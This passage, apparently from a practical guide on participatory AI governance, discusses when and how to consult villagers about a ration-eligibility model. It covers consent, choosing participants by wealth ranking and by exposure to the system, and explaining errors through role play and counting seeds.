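Tuck and Yang describe how the Havasupai, a tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, let an Arizona State University researcher take their blood for a study of diabetes. She and her students also used the samples, without permission, to study schizophrenia and the tribe's geographic origins. The samples led to more than two dozen publications, and the tribe later won a settlement. Likewise, villagers who agree to discuss a model have not agreed to let what they say be used to train it.

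*Data Rich* (Hao, 2026) describes a better example. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built a tool to transcribe its archive of elders' speech so that people learning the language could use the recordings. It kept checking that the community wanted the technology and refused to hand the data to large technology companies. Te Hiku could do this because it held the recordings and ran the project. Families on a ration list hold neither the records nor the model, so they would depend on the food office to give them similar control.

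### Replies to the charge

Some practitioners prefer a quick, honest extraction to a slow exercise in empowerment. Katja Jassey, who worked at the Swedish aid agency Sida, asked what had been so bad about RRA that aid programmes had to drop it, when PRA takes so much time from hard-working people. A project manager in Nepal wondered why villagers should spend two years working out that they wanted a school when somebody could have built it in the meantime. In Chambers's own comparison, RRA helps outsiders learn something useful, a purpose that PRA does not replace. Cornwall and Pratt suggest that a half-day under a tree may be more honest than a longer exercise if the donor only wants to legitimise a project it has already chosen.

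This reply is right about time. If the food office only needs to know which flags are wrong, an official could spend an hour with each of the 20 families, 20 hours in all. Thirty villagers attending two four-hour meetings would give up a total of 240 hours to do a check that is the office's job. Extracting information can be acceptable when it has a clear use, the people who supply it know that use, and they can refuse. But a quick check of the flags is not a consultation on how to govern the model. A half-day sham consultation wastes less of the villagers' time than a week-long one, but it gives the donor the same misleading report.

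People who run brief consultations on AI defend them similarly. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers held one-off workshops to learn what members of a community wanted from such images. They note that a light approach can reduce the work people have to do, but concede that it could become exploitative if researchers misuse the results or pay too little. How researchers use the results and how much they pay seem to matter more than the length of the workshop.

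A weightier objection to staying away is that the food office, as deployer, will then decide without hearing from the villagers, probably with advice from whoever supplied the model. Birhane and colleagues argue that projects fail when they rest only on the views of technical experts and elites. Bismillah Bee's case fits this argument, since a single conversation at her house might have shown that the family had no car. Organisers therefore can't assume that cancelling does no harm.

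However, this objection justifies asking people only where their answer could affect the decision. Where it could not, the office decides alone whether or not it holds a meeting, but a meeting gives it photographs of villagers placing seeds in a grid to show a judge or a journalist. The villagers could end up worse off than if nobody had come, because they would find it harder to complain that they had no say.

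Outsiders who cancel the exercise on a village's behalf are also making a choice for it. A charity in the state capital might decide that the villagers have had enough visits from consultants, when the villagers would have welcomed a chance to confront the food office. The organisers should therefore ask them, on a short visit or through somebody they trust, before planning anything larger. They must also accept a refusal, such as the one a village gave the team in a project that the anthropologist David Mosse described.

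### A test to apply before anyone travels

The organisers can get most of the answers they need by letter or telephone. They should ask the food office to reply in writing, and have somebody read the replies aloud when they approach the village.

1. Is a decision still open? *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that participation must begin when a city commissions and buys a system, and not be limited to feedback afterwards. With a model already in use, the purchase is over, but the office may still have to renew the contract, run the model again next year or decide whether to visit families before removing them. The organisers need a date and a list of the options that remain. If the only open question is the wording of the removal letter, they should not take up two days of anybody's time.

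2. Who holds the decision? A district officer may have no power to change software that the state government bought. Whoever does have the power should be named in the invitation and should promise to reply by a fixed date, with reasons. If that person refuses, the organisers could go ahead only if the villagers want the exercise for their own purposes, such as a complaint or a court case.

3. Can the answer be "stop"? In the fullest kind of participation that Sloane and colleagues describe, people help to decide if a model should exist as well as how it should work, according to the summary in *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024). Few food offices will offer that. A narrower exercise can still be worthwhile, since a rule that somebody must visit before the grain stops could protect all 8 wrongly flagged families. But the organisers must tell people at the outset that stopping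 the model is not on offer, record any demand to stop it anyway, and never describe the result as consent.

4. What do participants gain? *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) raises the question of how people can benefit beyond a shopping voucher. Pay is still the place to start. The 240 hours in the example come to 30 eight-hour days, and the organisers should budget for at least 30 days' wages. They should pay people who disagree, fall silent or leave early, and the office must guarantee that nobody's grain depends on attending. The villagers should also get something that lasts longer than the money, such as a halt to removals until the office has replied.

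5. Who keeps the record? The villagers should keep the original, and the office should agree in writing not to use it to train a model or to remove a household. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that tracks what people contributed and what influence it had, even if the agency changes its supplier. That would make it harder for the office to forget what it heard. The warning in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* applies to ledgers too, so this one would need room for people who refused to take part and for their reasons, if they chose to give any.

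6. What would lead the organisers to cancel? They should write this down before they accept any money. Good reasons would include an office that has already decided, one that will not promise to leave the participants' grain alone, and a village that says no. Tuck and Yang add reasons that apply to well-meaning organisers. Research is the wrong tool, they argue, when the researcher already knows what she wants it to say, when the audience is completely closed to hearing it, or when she wants to repeat an existing message in the voices of the community. A campaign group that has made up its mind to get the model banned should say so in its own name.

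A consultant who would lose the fee by cancelling will rarely recommend it. The funder should therefore pay for this preliminary work separately, and pay the same amount whatever the consultant recommends. It would also help to give the final say to someone with no stake in the contract, and to let the villagers call off the exercise at any point, even after it has started.

If the organisers cancel, they can spend the rest of the budget on something more useful. Tuck and Yang mention letters, open houses and community talks as alternatives to research. For the 8 families, the best use of the money might be to pay someone who can trace a mistaken record and go with them to the food office, as ASEEM did for Bee.

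## Choosing who takes part: wealth ranking and its limits

Once a village has agreed to the exercise, the organisers have to decide whom to invite. An open invitation mostly brings people who live nearby, have a free afternoon and are used to speaking in front of officials. A lottery is fairer but can easily miss the people who matter most. If the organisers draw 30 of the 200 households on the ration list at random, they will get an average of 1.2 of the 8 families that the model wrongly flagged, and about 27 percent of draws will include none of them.

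PRA practitioners usually start with wealth ranking and then invite people from each resulting group. Wealth ranking has a better record than most PRA tools, but it was designed for situations where nobody loses anything by being ranked.

### What a short visit would hide

Chambers lists five biases in city professionals' brief visits to villages. Each would also distort what a visitor learns about an AI system.

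| Bias | What visitors do | What they could miss about the ration model |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Stay near cities, roads and village centres | Families on the outskirts, whom officials are least likely to visit before accepting a flag |
| Project | Go where a project is getting special attention | How the office handles errors outside its pilot village, where it has no extra staff to correct them |
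| Person | Meet men, elites and users of a service more than women, the poor and non-users | Families that have already lost their grain |
| Seasonal | Come when it is dry and cool | What a lost ration means in the rains, when food and work may be short |
| Diplomatic | Avoid giving offence by asking to see bad conditions | Anybody whom the food office would be embarrassed to introduce |

The person bias is especially hard to avoid here. A family that the model removed last year is no longer on the list of 200 households and has little reason to queue at the ration shop. Organisers who recruit from the list or the queue will hear only from people who still get their grain, and may conclude that the system works well. They should therefore start with a map of the whole village.

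### Sorting households into piles

The anthropologist Barbara Grandin set out the method in a field manual, *Wealth Ranking in Smallholder Communities* (1988), which includes a case study with Maasai people in Kenya. Guijt (1992), in *A user's note*, condensed it, with material from another guide, into a few pages of instructions. They run roughly as follows:

1. The facilitator asks how families in the area organise themselves, and agrees with residents on the unit to rank. This could be a household or a group of people who cook together. They also agree on a local word for well-being.
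2. Residents draw a social map that shows who lives where. The facilitator makes a card for each household, with its name and a number. If the names come from a census or clinic records, each informant checks that nobody is missing.
3. An informant who knows the community well sits down with the facilitator in a quiet place. The facilitator shuffles the cards and reads out each name, and the informant puts the card in a pile with households that are about equally well off. Informants can make as many piles as they like and move cards at any time, and they do not have to be able to read.
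4. The facilitator reads each pile back so that the informant can correct it. If one pile is very large, the facilitator asks whether to divide it.
5. The informant explains what the households in each pile have in common, and the facilitator writes down these criteria.
6. At least two more informants, or small groups, sort the same cards separately.

Guijt advises ranking no more than about 100 households, all of whom know one another well. Ranking the ration village would require dividing it into at least two neighbourhoods, each with its own informants.

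Because informants make different numbers of piles, the facilitator has to convert the piles to a common scale. Grandin's score is the number of the pile, counting the richest as pile 1, divided by the number of piles that the informant made, times 100. The poorest pile therefore always scores 100. In this invented example, the three informants made 4, 5 and 3 piles:

| Household | First informant (4 piles) | Second informant (5 piles) | Third informant (3 piles) | Mean |
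|---|---|---|---|---|
| The widow | Pile 4: 100 | Pile 4: 80 | Pile 3: 100 | 93 |
| The tractor owner | Pile 1: 25 | Pile 1: 20 | Pile 1: 33 | 26 |
| A tea seller | Pile 1: 25 | Pile 5: 100 | Pile 2: 67 | 64 |

The tea seller's household has a mean score in the middle of the range, but only one of the three informants ranked it there. One of the others may know about a debt, or may dislike the tea seller. Guijt recommends treating such scores with care and finding out why the informants disagree. She also leaves out any household that fewer than two informants have ranked.

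The facilitator then lines up the cards by average score and looks for large gaps, which mark the boundaries between groups. There should be no more groups than the average number of piles, here 4, because a finer division would imply more precision than the informants claimed.

The criteria informants use can be as useful as the scores. If informants say the poorest families are those with no adult son at home, but the model uses only land, vehicles, electricity bills and jobs, the organisers already have a mismatch to discuss.

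### How far neighbours agree

If wealth ranking works, informants who sort the cards separately should put the households in a similar order. Researchers usually measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. According to Chambers, Grandin compared 41 informants across 12 rankings and found an average correlation of 0.77 between informants, with a range of 0.59 to 0.96. The average correlation between an informant's ranking and the final score was higher, at 0.91, partly because that score includes the informant's own ranking.

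Informants can agree and still be wrong, for instance if they all believe the same old gossip. In 1992 a department of the Christian Medical College in Vellore, South India, tested wealth ranking against a survey. Five experienced investigators asked 412 households about their housing, caste, education, work, belongings and income, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. Groups of knowledgeable local men and women classified the same households. The groups also considered factors such as debts, the ability to repay them, and whether a job was permanent.

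The two classifications matched for 62 percent of households. Senior researchers then investigated about half of the mismatches in detail, with home visits, and decided that the community was right in 92 percent of them, or roughly 72 of 78 households. This result rests on the researchers' own judgement, and Chambers does not say whether they knew which classification had come from the villagers. They also looked only at mismatches, so they would have missed any household that both methods had misclassified.

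A test in western Honduras went much worse. *How Reliable Are Group Informant Ratings?* (Bergeron, Morris and Medina Banegas, 1998) describes 20 workshops in 13 communities with small farmers who belonged to the same project groups and mostly knew one another well. The farmers split into 123 small teams, and each team sorted the families in its project group into three categories: always enough food, problems in some years, and problems every year. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median was just under 0.3, and 39 of the 55 values were in the range the researchers considered poor.

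These figures aren't directly comparable with Grandin's. Two informants can rank households in much the same order but draw the line between "poor" and "very poor" in different places, which lowers kappa more than it lowers a rank correlation. The Honduran farmers also had to use the researchers' categories instead of their own, and they agreed least about the middle one. Perhaps most importantly, all of them were poor, with no more than 10 hectares of land, so they were trying to distinguish between families in similar circumstances.

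The families on a ration list are also mostly poor. Neighbours could easily say which of them owns a tractor, but the Honduran results suggest that neighbours would disagree about which families fall just above or below an income limit.

Bergeron and colleagues found two other problems that organisers can address. Agreement fell by about 0.065 for every ten days after the facilitators' training, possibly because the facilitators got bored or started to hurry. Women were 49 percent more likely than men to rate a family as short of food every year, although the difference was reversed in two of the six villages where the researchers could compare them. In a Bangladeshi study that Chambers cites, men's and women's groups ranked wealth very similarly but gave households similar ratings for health in only about 40 percent of cases. Organisers who have only men sort the cards may therefore identify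 a different set of vulnerable families than women would.

### Trials with money at stake

A stronger test is to let rankings decide who gets a benefit, and to choose at random which places use them. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues did this with the Indonesian government in 640 neighbourhoods averaging 54 households each (*Targeting the Poor*, 2012). Selected households received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a labourer's daily wage.

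In about a third of the neighbourhoods, officials went door to door recording 49 indicators, such as the type of roof and whether the family had a motorbike, and used a formula to predict how much each household consumed. In another third, residents met and ranked households from poorest to best off by hanging name cards on a string. In the remaining neighbourhoods, residents ranked every household and officials then applied the formula to those ranked poorest.

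The researchers had already surveyed what a sample of households consumed. They counted an error whenever a household consuming less than about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices, didn't get the payment or a household above that line did. The formula misclassified 30 percent of households. The other two methods misclassified about 3 percentage points more, a difference that was only weakly significant. The community meetings identified the very poorest about as well as the formula did.

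Residents preferred the meetings. They made 60 percent fewer complaints than under the formula and wanted fewer changes to the list. Local leaders did not appear to steer the money to their families. Only leaders could attend in a randomly chosen half of the neighbourhoods that held meetings, and the error rate there was no different from the rate in the other half. Under community ranking, leaders and their relatives were less likely to be on the list, whatever their income.

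Alatas and colleagues concluded that the villagers mainly had a different idea of poverty. For instance, the villagers considered widows poorer than other people who consumed the same amount. The trial's scoring counts this as an error, but a neighbour might reply that a widow has fewer ways to earn money if something goes wrong. The food office's figure of 93 percent correct also depends on the office's definition of who is entitled, and villagers might want to change that definition before they discuss the software.

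The trial also showed that people get tired. The meetings lasted about an hour and 40 minutes on average. The researchers randomised the order of the cards and found that the rankings were more accurate than the formula at the start of a meeting but became less accurate as it went on. Facilitators should therefore shuffle the cards and allow breaks. If they work through the village street by street, the same families may always be ranked at the end, when accuracy is lower.

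More recent evidence is less favourable to ranking by neighbours. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared community ranking in southern Bangladesh with a formula based on survey data and a machine-learning model. The model predicted a household's consumption from 1,578 statistics about how its members used their phones. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, between 12 and 25 residents from different backgrounds ranked the households. The formula was best at identifying the households that consumed least, the phone model was second, and the community rankings were last.

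An algorithm, then, can identify poor households better than their neighbours can, at least if poverty means low consumption. A food office could cite this finding against organisers who claim that villagers always know best. But in slides on the same research, Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues report that people considered community ranking fairer and were more satisfied with it. A consultation on governance deals with both a method's accuracy and whether people accept it, which are separate questions.

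Aiken and colleagues also asked households in a survey to rate eight randomly chosen neighbours in private. The average ratings were about as accurate as the phone model and more accurate than the public meetings. Privacy may have helped people to be frank. However, survey respondents had no reason to think their ratings would affect anybody's income, whereas people at the meetings knew from the start that the 20 percent of households ranked poorest would get cash. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, but both are reasons not to have villagers rank one another in front of a food officer.

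### Chambers's four conditions

Chambers suggests that people's rankings tend to agree when four conditions hold:

- The information is common knowledge.
- People share the criteria and understand them well.
- They are intensely interested in what they are ranking.
- They see no advantage in giving false or misleading judgements.

He thought these conditions were quite common in the early 1990s. In the ration village, people would certainly be interested, and most would know who has land or a tractor, though perhaps not who is in debt. They are less certain to share the same criteria, as the Honduran workshops showed. The last condition clearly fails, because a neighbour could lose food as a result of the ranking.

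Somebody with a grudge could put a family in a richer pile, but people seem more likely to protect one another by putting nearly everyone in the poorest pile, including the 6 households that still draw a ration they are not entitled to. Informants who did this would agree closely, so the usual check for agreement would not reveal it. Chambers warns that answers given out of prudence or politeness can be consistent and still untrue. He also notes that some informants are reluctant or unreliable when they rank themselves, close relatives or friends.

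Rankings can still work when something is at stake. MYRADA, an NGO in South India, has used them to choose households for anti-poverty programmes. Separate groups rank the households and then meet to settle their differences. The Indonesian meetings also produced reasonable lists when money depended on them. But in these cases people were deciding who would gain something. A mistake in Indonesia meant a neighbour did not receive an extra $3, while a mistake in the ration village could end a family's regular supply of grain.

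An honest ranking could also do harm. If the food office got hold of it, officials would have a second list of households to investigate, compiled by those households' neighbours.

### Sorting by exposure to the system

Fortunately, the organisers don't need to know who is rich. They need groups of people whose experience of the model differs, and wealth is only a rough guide to that. The widow and her neighbour may be equally poor, but only one of them is about to lose her grain. It would be more useful to sort households by how exposed they are to the system. Guijt's instructions already allow for something similar, since they suggest that informants pick out households that matter for the subject at hand, such as those that have received credit. For the ration model, three things seem most relevant:

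- Dependence on the grain. Informants could make one pile for households that would hardly notice if it stopped, one for those that would have to borrow, and one for those that would miss meals.
- Access to a phone. Some households have their own, some borrow one, and some have none. If the office announces removals by text message, a family without a phone may find out only when the shop turns it away.
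- Past removal. Some families have had their ration stopped when they believed they were entitled to it, and may or may not have got it back.

Phone access matters even more where the system itself uses phone data. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) describes a test on 535 phone-owning households in poor villages in Afghanistan, in which a model based on phone records identified the poorest nearly as accurately as standard methods. But the approach is much less useful where few people own phones. In the Bangladeshi programme, the 4 percent of households without a phone were ineligible. People without phones have a strong interest in how such a system works, but organisers who recruit by telephone will never reach them.

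Neighbours can sort households by dependence and phone access, since both are fairly visible and less sensitive than income. The facilitator should ask each household about past removal in private, because a family may not want the neighbours to discuss why an official called it undeserving.

The organisers should then reserve places for the families with most at stake. They could give 15 of the 30 places to the 20 flagged families by lottery. The lottery would include all 20 because nobody yet knows for certain which 8 were wrongly flagged. Since only 12 were correctly flagged, at least 3 of the 8 would get a place, and on average 6 would. Some of the remaining places should go to families that lost their ration in earlier years, and the rest could go to households that depend on the grain but have never been flagged, and to some that hardly need it. People in this last group might be the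 most eager to see undeserving families removed, and the other participants ought to hear their reasons.

With this arrangement, flagged families would make up half the participants but only a tenth of the list, so a show of hands would not represent the village's opinion. The organisers should form separate groups and keep their results separate, which also makes it harder for a few powerful people to speak for everyone.

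However, a separate group for flagged families can expose them, because anyone who sees them sitting together will know they were flagged. To reduce this risk, the organisers can give the groups neutral names, such as the names of trees, let people choose a different group without explaining why, and hold the meetings at different times or places. In a very small village, it may be safer to mix the groups or talk to some families at home.

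### Keeping the cards from the food office

Guijt warns that organisers must take great care over where they keep the results of a ranking and who uses them, because a community that finds its information misused will not trust the method again. In AI governance work, the deployer is the most obvious party to misuse it. No official should be in the room during the sorting, and nobody should photograph the piles. The cards can carry numbers or symbols in place of names, as long as a resident the others trust keeps the key.

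Once the groups have formed, the villagers could burn the cards. They need a lasting record of what they decide about the model, but they have little further use for a list of who goes hungry. Even if the office has promised in writing not to use such information against anyone, a new district officer might interpret the promise differently and demand the cards. The organisers should report only how many people were in each group, and should leave out even that number for groups of two or three, since the office could probably work out who the members were.

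### Getting people to come

Participatory AI projects often fail to reach the people a system makes decisions about. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 projects, mostly from richer countries, and interviewed five researchers about how they found participants. Only 14 projects involved people subject to an AI system's decisions, while 24 involved people who would use its output and 23 involved people who supplied or labelled data. In the ration example, this would mean consulting the food officers and the clerks who type in the records, but not the families.

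Researchers started recruitment in 24 projects and participants in only 5. Most often, in 22 projects, people were recruited through an organisation such as a charity, a university or an online community. All five interviewees also relied heavily on personal contacts. They had good reason to, because a local organisation already knows people and has some of their trust, and approaching strangers often fails. But one interviewee warned that researchers who recruit too much from their own circles keep hearing from "the same people with the same interests".

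A charity that helps families appeal against removals, as ASEEM does in Hyderabad, would be an obvious partner for the ration exercise. It would know many people who had been wrongly flagged, but would be less likely to know those who had given up without complaining or who thought the removals were fair. The organisers could also find people through a different route, such as a women's savings group or the ration shop, and check both against the cards to see which households neither had reached.

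Many people stay away even when everyone is invited. In Honduras, Bergeron and colleagues invited all the adults in project households, but no women came in at least five of the 13 communities. In Indonesia, facilitators went door to door to encourage people to come, and on average 45 percent of households attended. Alatas and colleagues held half their meetings after 7:30 in the evening, when men with daytime jobs could come, and the rest in the afternoon, when they expected more women. Organisers in the ration village could ask each group when it is free, and should ask in person at households without a phone.

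Some people will still say no. Researchers rarely record refusals and failed approaches, but Kim and colleagues recommend that they do. Of the 37 projects, 20 did not fully document how they had recruited each group. For the ration exercise, the organisers would only need to count how many households they invited from each group and how many came, refused or never answered. They should not write down the names of those who refused.

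The count is most useful before the meeting starts. If 15 flagged families have places and only 4 accept, the organisers should find out why before going ahead. The families may be busy with the harvest, in which case a new date will help. They may also fear that the food office will hear what they say, in which case the organisers have to deal with that fear first.

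## Explaining the system without text

Villagers who accept the invitation will know a lot about one another's circumstances but possibly nothing about the model. Some may think a clerk, rather than the model, struck their neighbour off the list. The organisers have to explain the model well enough for villagers to judge it, using speech and things they can see or handle, without telling them what to conclude.

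### What people need to know

Anyone who wants a say in how the food office uses the model needs answers to six questions.

| Question | What to explain about the ration model |
|---|---|
| What does it decide? | It flags households for removal. The office must say whether a flag alone can stop the grain. |
| What data does it use? | Government records of land, vehicles, electricity bills and jobs |
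| How often is it wrong, and about whom? | 8 of the 20 flagged households are entitled, and 6 that are not entitled go unflagged. Widows or people with common names may be at greater risk. |
| What did the office do before? | Officers checked the list by hand, with faults of their own. |
| Who can overrule it? | Which official can restore a family's grain, on what evidence, and how quickly |
| Can anyone stop it? | Who could switch the model off, and whether that person is willing to consider it |

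The organisers can leave out what type of model it is and how engineers trained it. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (2024), Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues found that health workers in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh cared more about what a diagnostic app did than how it worked. The workers compared the app to a thermometer, which they used without knowing how it worked.

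Even so, people who use a thermometer should know that it reads too low if they take it out early. Likewise, the organisers should explain how the model works wherever this accounts for an error or points to something the office could change, as with the name match that put the widow on the list.

Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia, in *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter*, make much the same distinction for farmers. If a company plugs an existing chatbot into a farming app, farmers need to know how it behaves, for instance that it wasn't trained on data from their farms and can sound certain when it is wrong. Farmers who help to build a system from scratch need to know more, such as where the data have gaps and what the system will count as a healthy crop. Both scenarios are invented, and the article doesn't test whether such knowledge helps. But it rightly points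 out that although farmers prefer short, clear advice, advice without reasons is harder to question, so they can only trust it blindly or ignore it. Villagers could easily follow the explanation "The computer finds families that are too rich", but it wouldn't give them any reasoning to question.

Organisers should not skip the last two questions, even though they are hardly about technology. *The Next Billion Users Will Not Read Your Consent Notices* (Vota, 2026) describes a study of 50 new smartphone users in urban India that shows why. One participant, a construction worker, had refused to give a ride app the permissions it requested. The app would not open, so she now presses "Allow" on everything. She understood her situation well but had no alternative. Other participants handed the phone to a son, a nephew or a shopkeeper whenever a question appeared. Organisers who explain the model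 only to a family's best-educated member should therefore not assume that anyone else will hear about it.

### What people new to AI make of it

Some of the best evidence on how people with little exposure to AI understand it comes from studies of India's community health workers, village women who receive a few weeks of training and then visit homes to give basic care and advice. Most of these workers have more schooling than the poorest families on a ration list, so those families may find AI harder to understand than the workers did.

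In *It cannot do all of my work* (Okolo, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), 21 health workers in Uttar Pradesh watched a short video in which a colleague scans a sick baby with a phone and an AI app diagnoses pneumonia. The script mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes. None of the women could say what AI was, though nine guessed that the app must be looking for symptoms through the camera. In telephone interviews, 17 said they would trust the app, and six would believe it over their own diagnosis. Fifteen were confident they would notice a wrong result, while only one thought she might miss an error. Many planned to run the test again until it came out right.

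The jaundice study that Okolo and Agarwal worked on went further by showing people explanations. Its 35 participants photographed a doll painted yellow, and a mock-up of an app gave a diagnosis along with pictures that highlighted the parts of the body behind it. The researchers had simplified two standard techniques for explaining AI and translated the text into Hindi. Almost everyone misread the pictures:

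- Only one of the 35 could make use of the colour bar that served as a key.
- Many took the highlighted areas for the parts of the baby that had jaundice. The pictures were meant to show which parts had influenced the app.
- One woman read "95% confidence" as a body temperature in Fahrenheit.
- When the researchers used larger pictures for likelier diagnoses, several women thought they were looking at children of different ages.

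The Hindi word for "predicted" also caused trouble, because it can mean "prophecy". Removing the colours helped a few participants, who had learned from health posters that green means safe and red means danger, but most still misunderstood.

Some of the women said that a machine could never be wrong. When a picture contradicted what they knew about jaundice, they doubted themselves. They still wanted explanations, and Okolo and colleagues found that the pictures strengthened the women's trust in the app even though the women had misunderstood them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) similarly found that people trusted an AI system more and felt they understood it better when they got written explanations as well as visual ones, but neither result shows that they did understand it.

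These results reflect problems with the pictures as well as gaps in people's knowledge of AI. Both techniques came from tools for software developers, and many graduates would struggle to read a scale that runs to minus 0.000010. It was also understandable that people believed an app that diagnosed jaundice in a bright yellow doll. Still, the studies suggest that telling people once that a system makes mistakes may have little effect. If a system wrongly records that a widow owns a tractor, villagers who believe computers are never wrong may conclude that she has been hiding it.

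### Scenes, role play and demonstrations

Freire's literacy teams used a technique he called codification. A codification is a picture or scene of a familiar situation that a group takes apart in discussion. For the ration model, it could work like this:

1. An artist draws a woman at the ration shop. The shopkeeper is looking at a small machine and shaking his head, and people are waiting behind her.
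2. The facilitator asks what is happening, and waits.
3. The group discusses why it is happening, whether it has happened here, and whom the woman could ask for help.
4. Somebody asks why the machine refused her. The facilitator then explains that software compares records, and how it can confuse two names.
5. The group decides what should have happened instead, and changes the drawing or asks for another.

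Freire wanted these pictures to be neither so obvious that they became propaganda nor so obscure that they became puzzles. The group may also see something the artist did not intend. In Santiago, a researcher who wanted to discuss alcoholism showed tenement residents a picture of a drunk man walking past three young men on a corner. The residents said the drunk was the only useful person there, because he was coming home from a badly paid job and worrying about his family. A facilitator who corrected them would have learned much less about why people drank.

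Showing an invented family in the picture also keeps the widow's own case out of public discussion. Munarini (2025), in *When no one shows up (at first)*, did similar work in Italy with an invented hiring tool called ARIA. Young adults discussed it stage by stage, beginning with whether the company needed AI at all. They were mostly students or professionals, so her workshops don't show how well an invented system works with people who cannot read.

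Reflect is a literacy method that combines Freire's ideas with PRA. The charity ActionAid piloted it in Uganda, Bangladesh and El Salvador in the mid-1990s. A group makes its own map, calendar or matrix on the ground and discusses it, instead of working through a printed textbook. The members then copy it onto paper with simple drawings and learn to write the words they have been using. Reflect groups usually meet for months, so a two-day consultation won't teach anyone to read, but its organisers can follow the same order. Villagers could lay out the route of a ration decision with objects, such as a brick for the records office, a phone for the model and a cup for the shop, then walk along it and discuss who could stop a mistake at each point. They could add written labels at the end if anybody wants them.

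Role play suits the later part of that route, after a family has lost its grain. One villager plays the mother, others play the shopkeeper, the clerk and the district officer, and another plays the model and may say only "match" or "no match". The mother goes to each of them to try to get her grain back. The group then works out how many days' wages she has lost and plays the scene again under a different rule, such as requiring somebody to visit her before her grain is stopped. Augusto Boal, a Brazilian theatre director who drew on Freire, developed this kind of play, in which spectators can step in and change the action.

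A real official should also take a turn, because people often describe their work differently from how they do it. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) had an actor phone 20 health workers in Rajasthan with scripted worries about family planning. The workers often responded by returning to health risks, denying the problem or promising help without saying what it would be. A food officer who can recite the appeals procedure might likewise just tell the mother that he will look into it. The health workers learned only afterwards that the calls were staged. The organisers should not copy this, since a villager who mistook a pretend removal for a real one could be very distressed.

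To show how the name matching goes wrong, the facilitator can let people try it themselves:

1. The facilitator reads out pairs of invented records, each with a name, a father's name and a street.
2. Participants say whether each pair describes one person or two, and what else they would need to know.
3. The facilitator runs the same pairs through the software and reads out its answers, including at least one that is wrong.
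4. The facilitator says which answer was wrong and why the software gave it.

If the office refuses to lend the software, a mock-up will do, as long as the facilitator says it is one. Step 4 is essential. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, deliberately gave health workers some wrong medical advice and told each worker about it before she left. A demonstration can show how a system errs, but it misleads people about how often. One wrong answer in four looks like an error rate of 25 percent, while a salesman who shows four right answers makes the system look as if it never errs.

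Where another village already has the model, a few participants could visit it and report back. With no official present, they should talk to families who lost their grain and to people who are glad that cheats have gone. The organisers should choose the village, because the food office would be tempted to pick one where it had already corrected the mistakes. If travel is too expensive or people can't leave their work, two residents of that village could come to the meeting instead.

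### Counting the errors with 200 seeds

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a score such as 85 percent on a standard test may mean little to an everyday user. The food office's 93 percent could also mislead people because it sounds excellent. To show what 93 percent means, the group needs 200 seeds of the same kind and some open ground.

1. Participants count out the seeds in tens. Each seed stands for one household on the list.
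2. Someone moves 20 seeds aside. These are the families the model has flagged, and all of them will lose their grain if the office simply follows it.
3. Someone puts a small stone beside 8 of the 20. These families are entitled to the grain.
4. Someone picks out 6 of the 180 seeds that stayed behind and puts a twig beside each. These families are not entitled, but the model missed them.
5. The group counts the seeds that have neither a stone nor a twig. There are 12 in the small pile and 174 in the large one, which makes 186.

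On paper, the result looks like this:

| | Not entitled | Entitled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 174 | 180 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

The office's figure of 93 percent is correct, but 174 of the 186 correct decisions are entitled families that the model left alone. The office is about to act only on the small pile of 20 removals, and 8 of those, or 40 percent, are wrong. Anyone can see on the ground that stones cover nearly half of that pile.

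The facilitator can then push all the seeds back together and ask how many households a model would get right if it never flagged anybody. It would be wrong about the 18 that are not entitled and right about the other 182, which is 91 percent. The real model's 93 percent is only 2 points better. It correctly removes 12 households and wrongly removes 8, so it gets 4 more right overall than a model that flags nobody. Some villagers may still think this worthwhile, especially if the village has too little grain to go round. Others may say that taking grain from a hungry widow is a worse mistake than giving it to a cheat with a full sack, though the percentage counts both mistakes equally.

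Nobody appears to have tested whether seeds explain an AI system's errors better than a percentage does to people who cannot read, but there are reasons to expect that they would. In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that university students solved many more probability problems when the figures were given as counts of people instead of percentages. In the Commons Connect pilots, stewards followed a row of numbers more easily than a graph. Seeds also avoid some of the problems in the jaundice study, because each one stands for a household, they are all the same size, and the participants move them. The facilitator should avoid red and green markers and ask a participant to explain the piles to a latecomer.

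The exercise requires the true numbers, which the office may not have. It would have to visit all 20 flagged families to find the 8, and many of the remaining 180 to find the 6. If it has visited none of them, the facilitator should leave the seeds unmarked and say that no one knows how many are wrong, which is worth learning. The facilitator can use figures from another village if they say where the figures came from. If there are records of removals under the old village officer, a second set of seeds should show them, because he may have been worse than the system. Nobody should ask which family a seed stands for, especially if it is one of the 6.

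### Whoever explains the system shapes the answer

A villager who has just heard a friendly official describe the model may praise it out of politeness, or because the official controls her grain. This effect can be large even when much less is at stake. In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, some university students and others rickshaw drivers. In one experiment, each man watched the same music video on two identical phones, and the interviewer mentioned that one phone used her new video player. Respondents were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer her phone as the other. Rickshaw drivers questioned by a foreign interviewer through a translator were about 5 times as likely to prefer hers. In another experiment, the drivers preferred the interviewer's video even after the researchers visibly lowered its quality.

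People who will praise a worse video to please a stranger may well praise a ration model for the same reason. The person who explains the model should therefore not have built it, bought it or campaigned against it, and should speak the villagers' language. A local facilitator won't remove the problem, because participants will still try to guess what the organisers want, and the opening talk may reveal it. Munarini began her workshops with ten minutes on hype, ethics-washing and bias. She added a positive example of a chatbot, but her audience could probably still tell that she was worried about AI.

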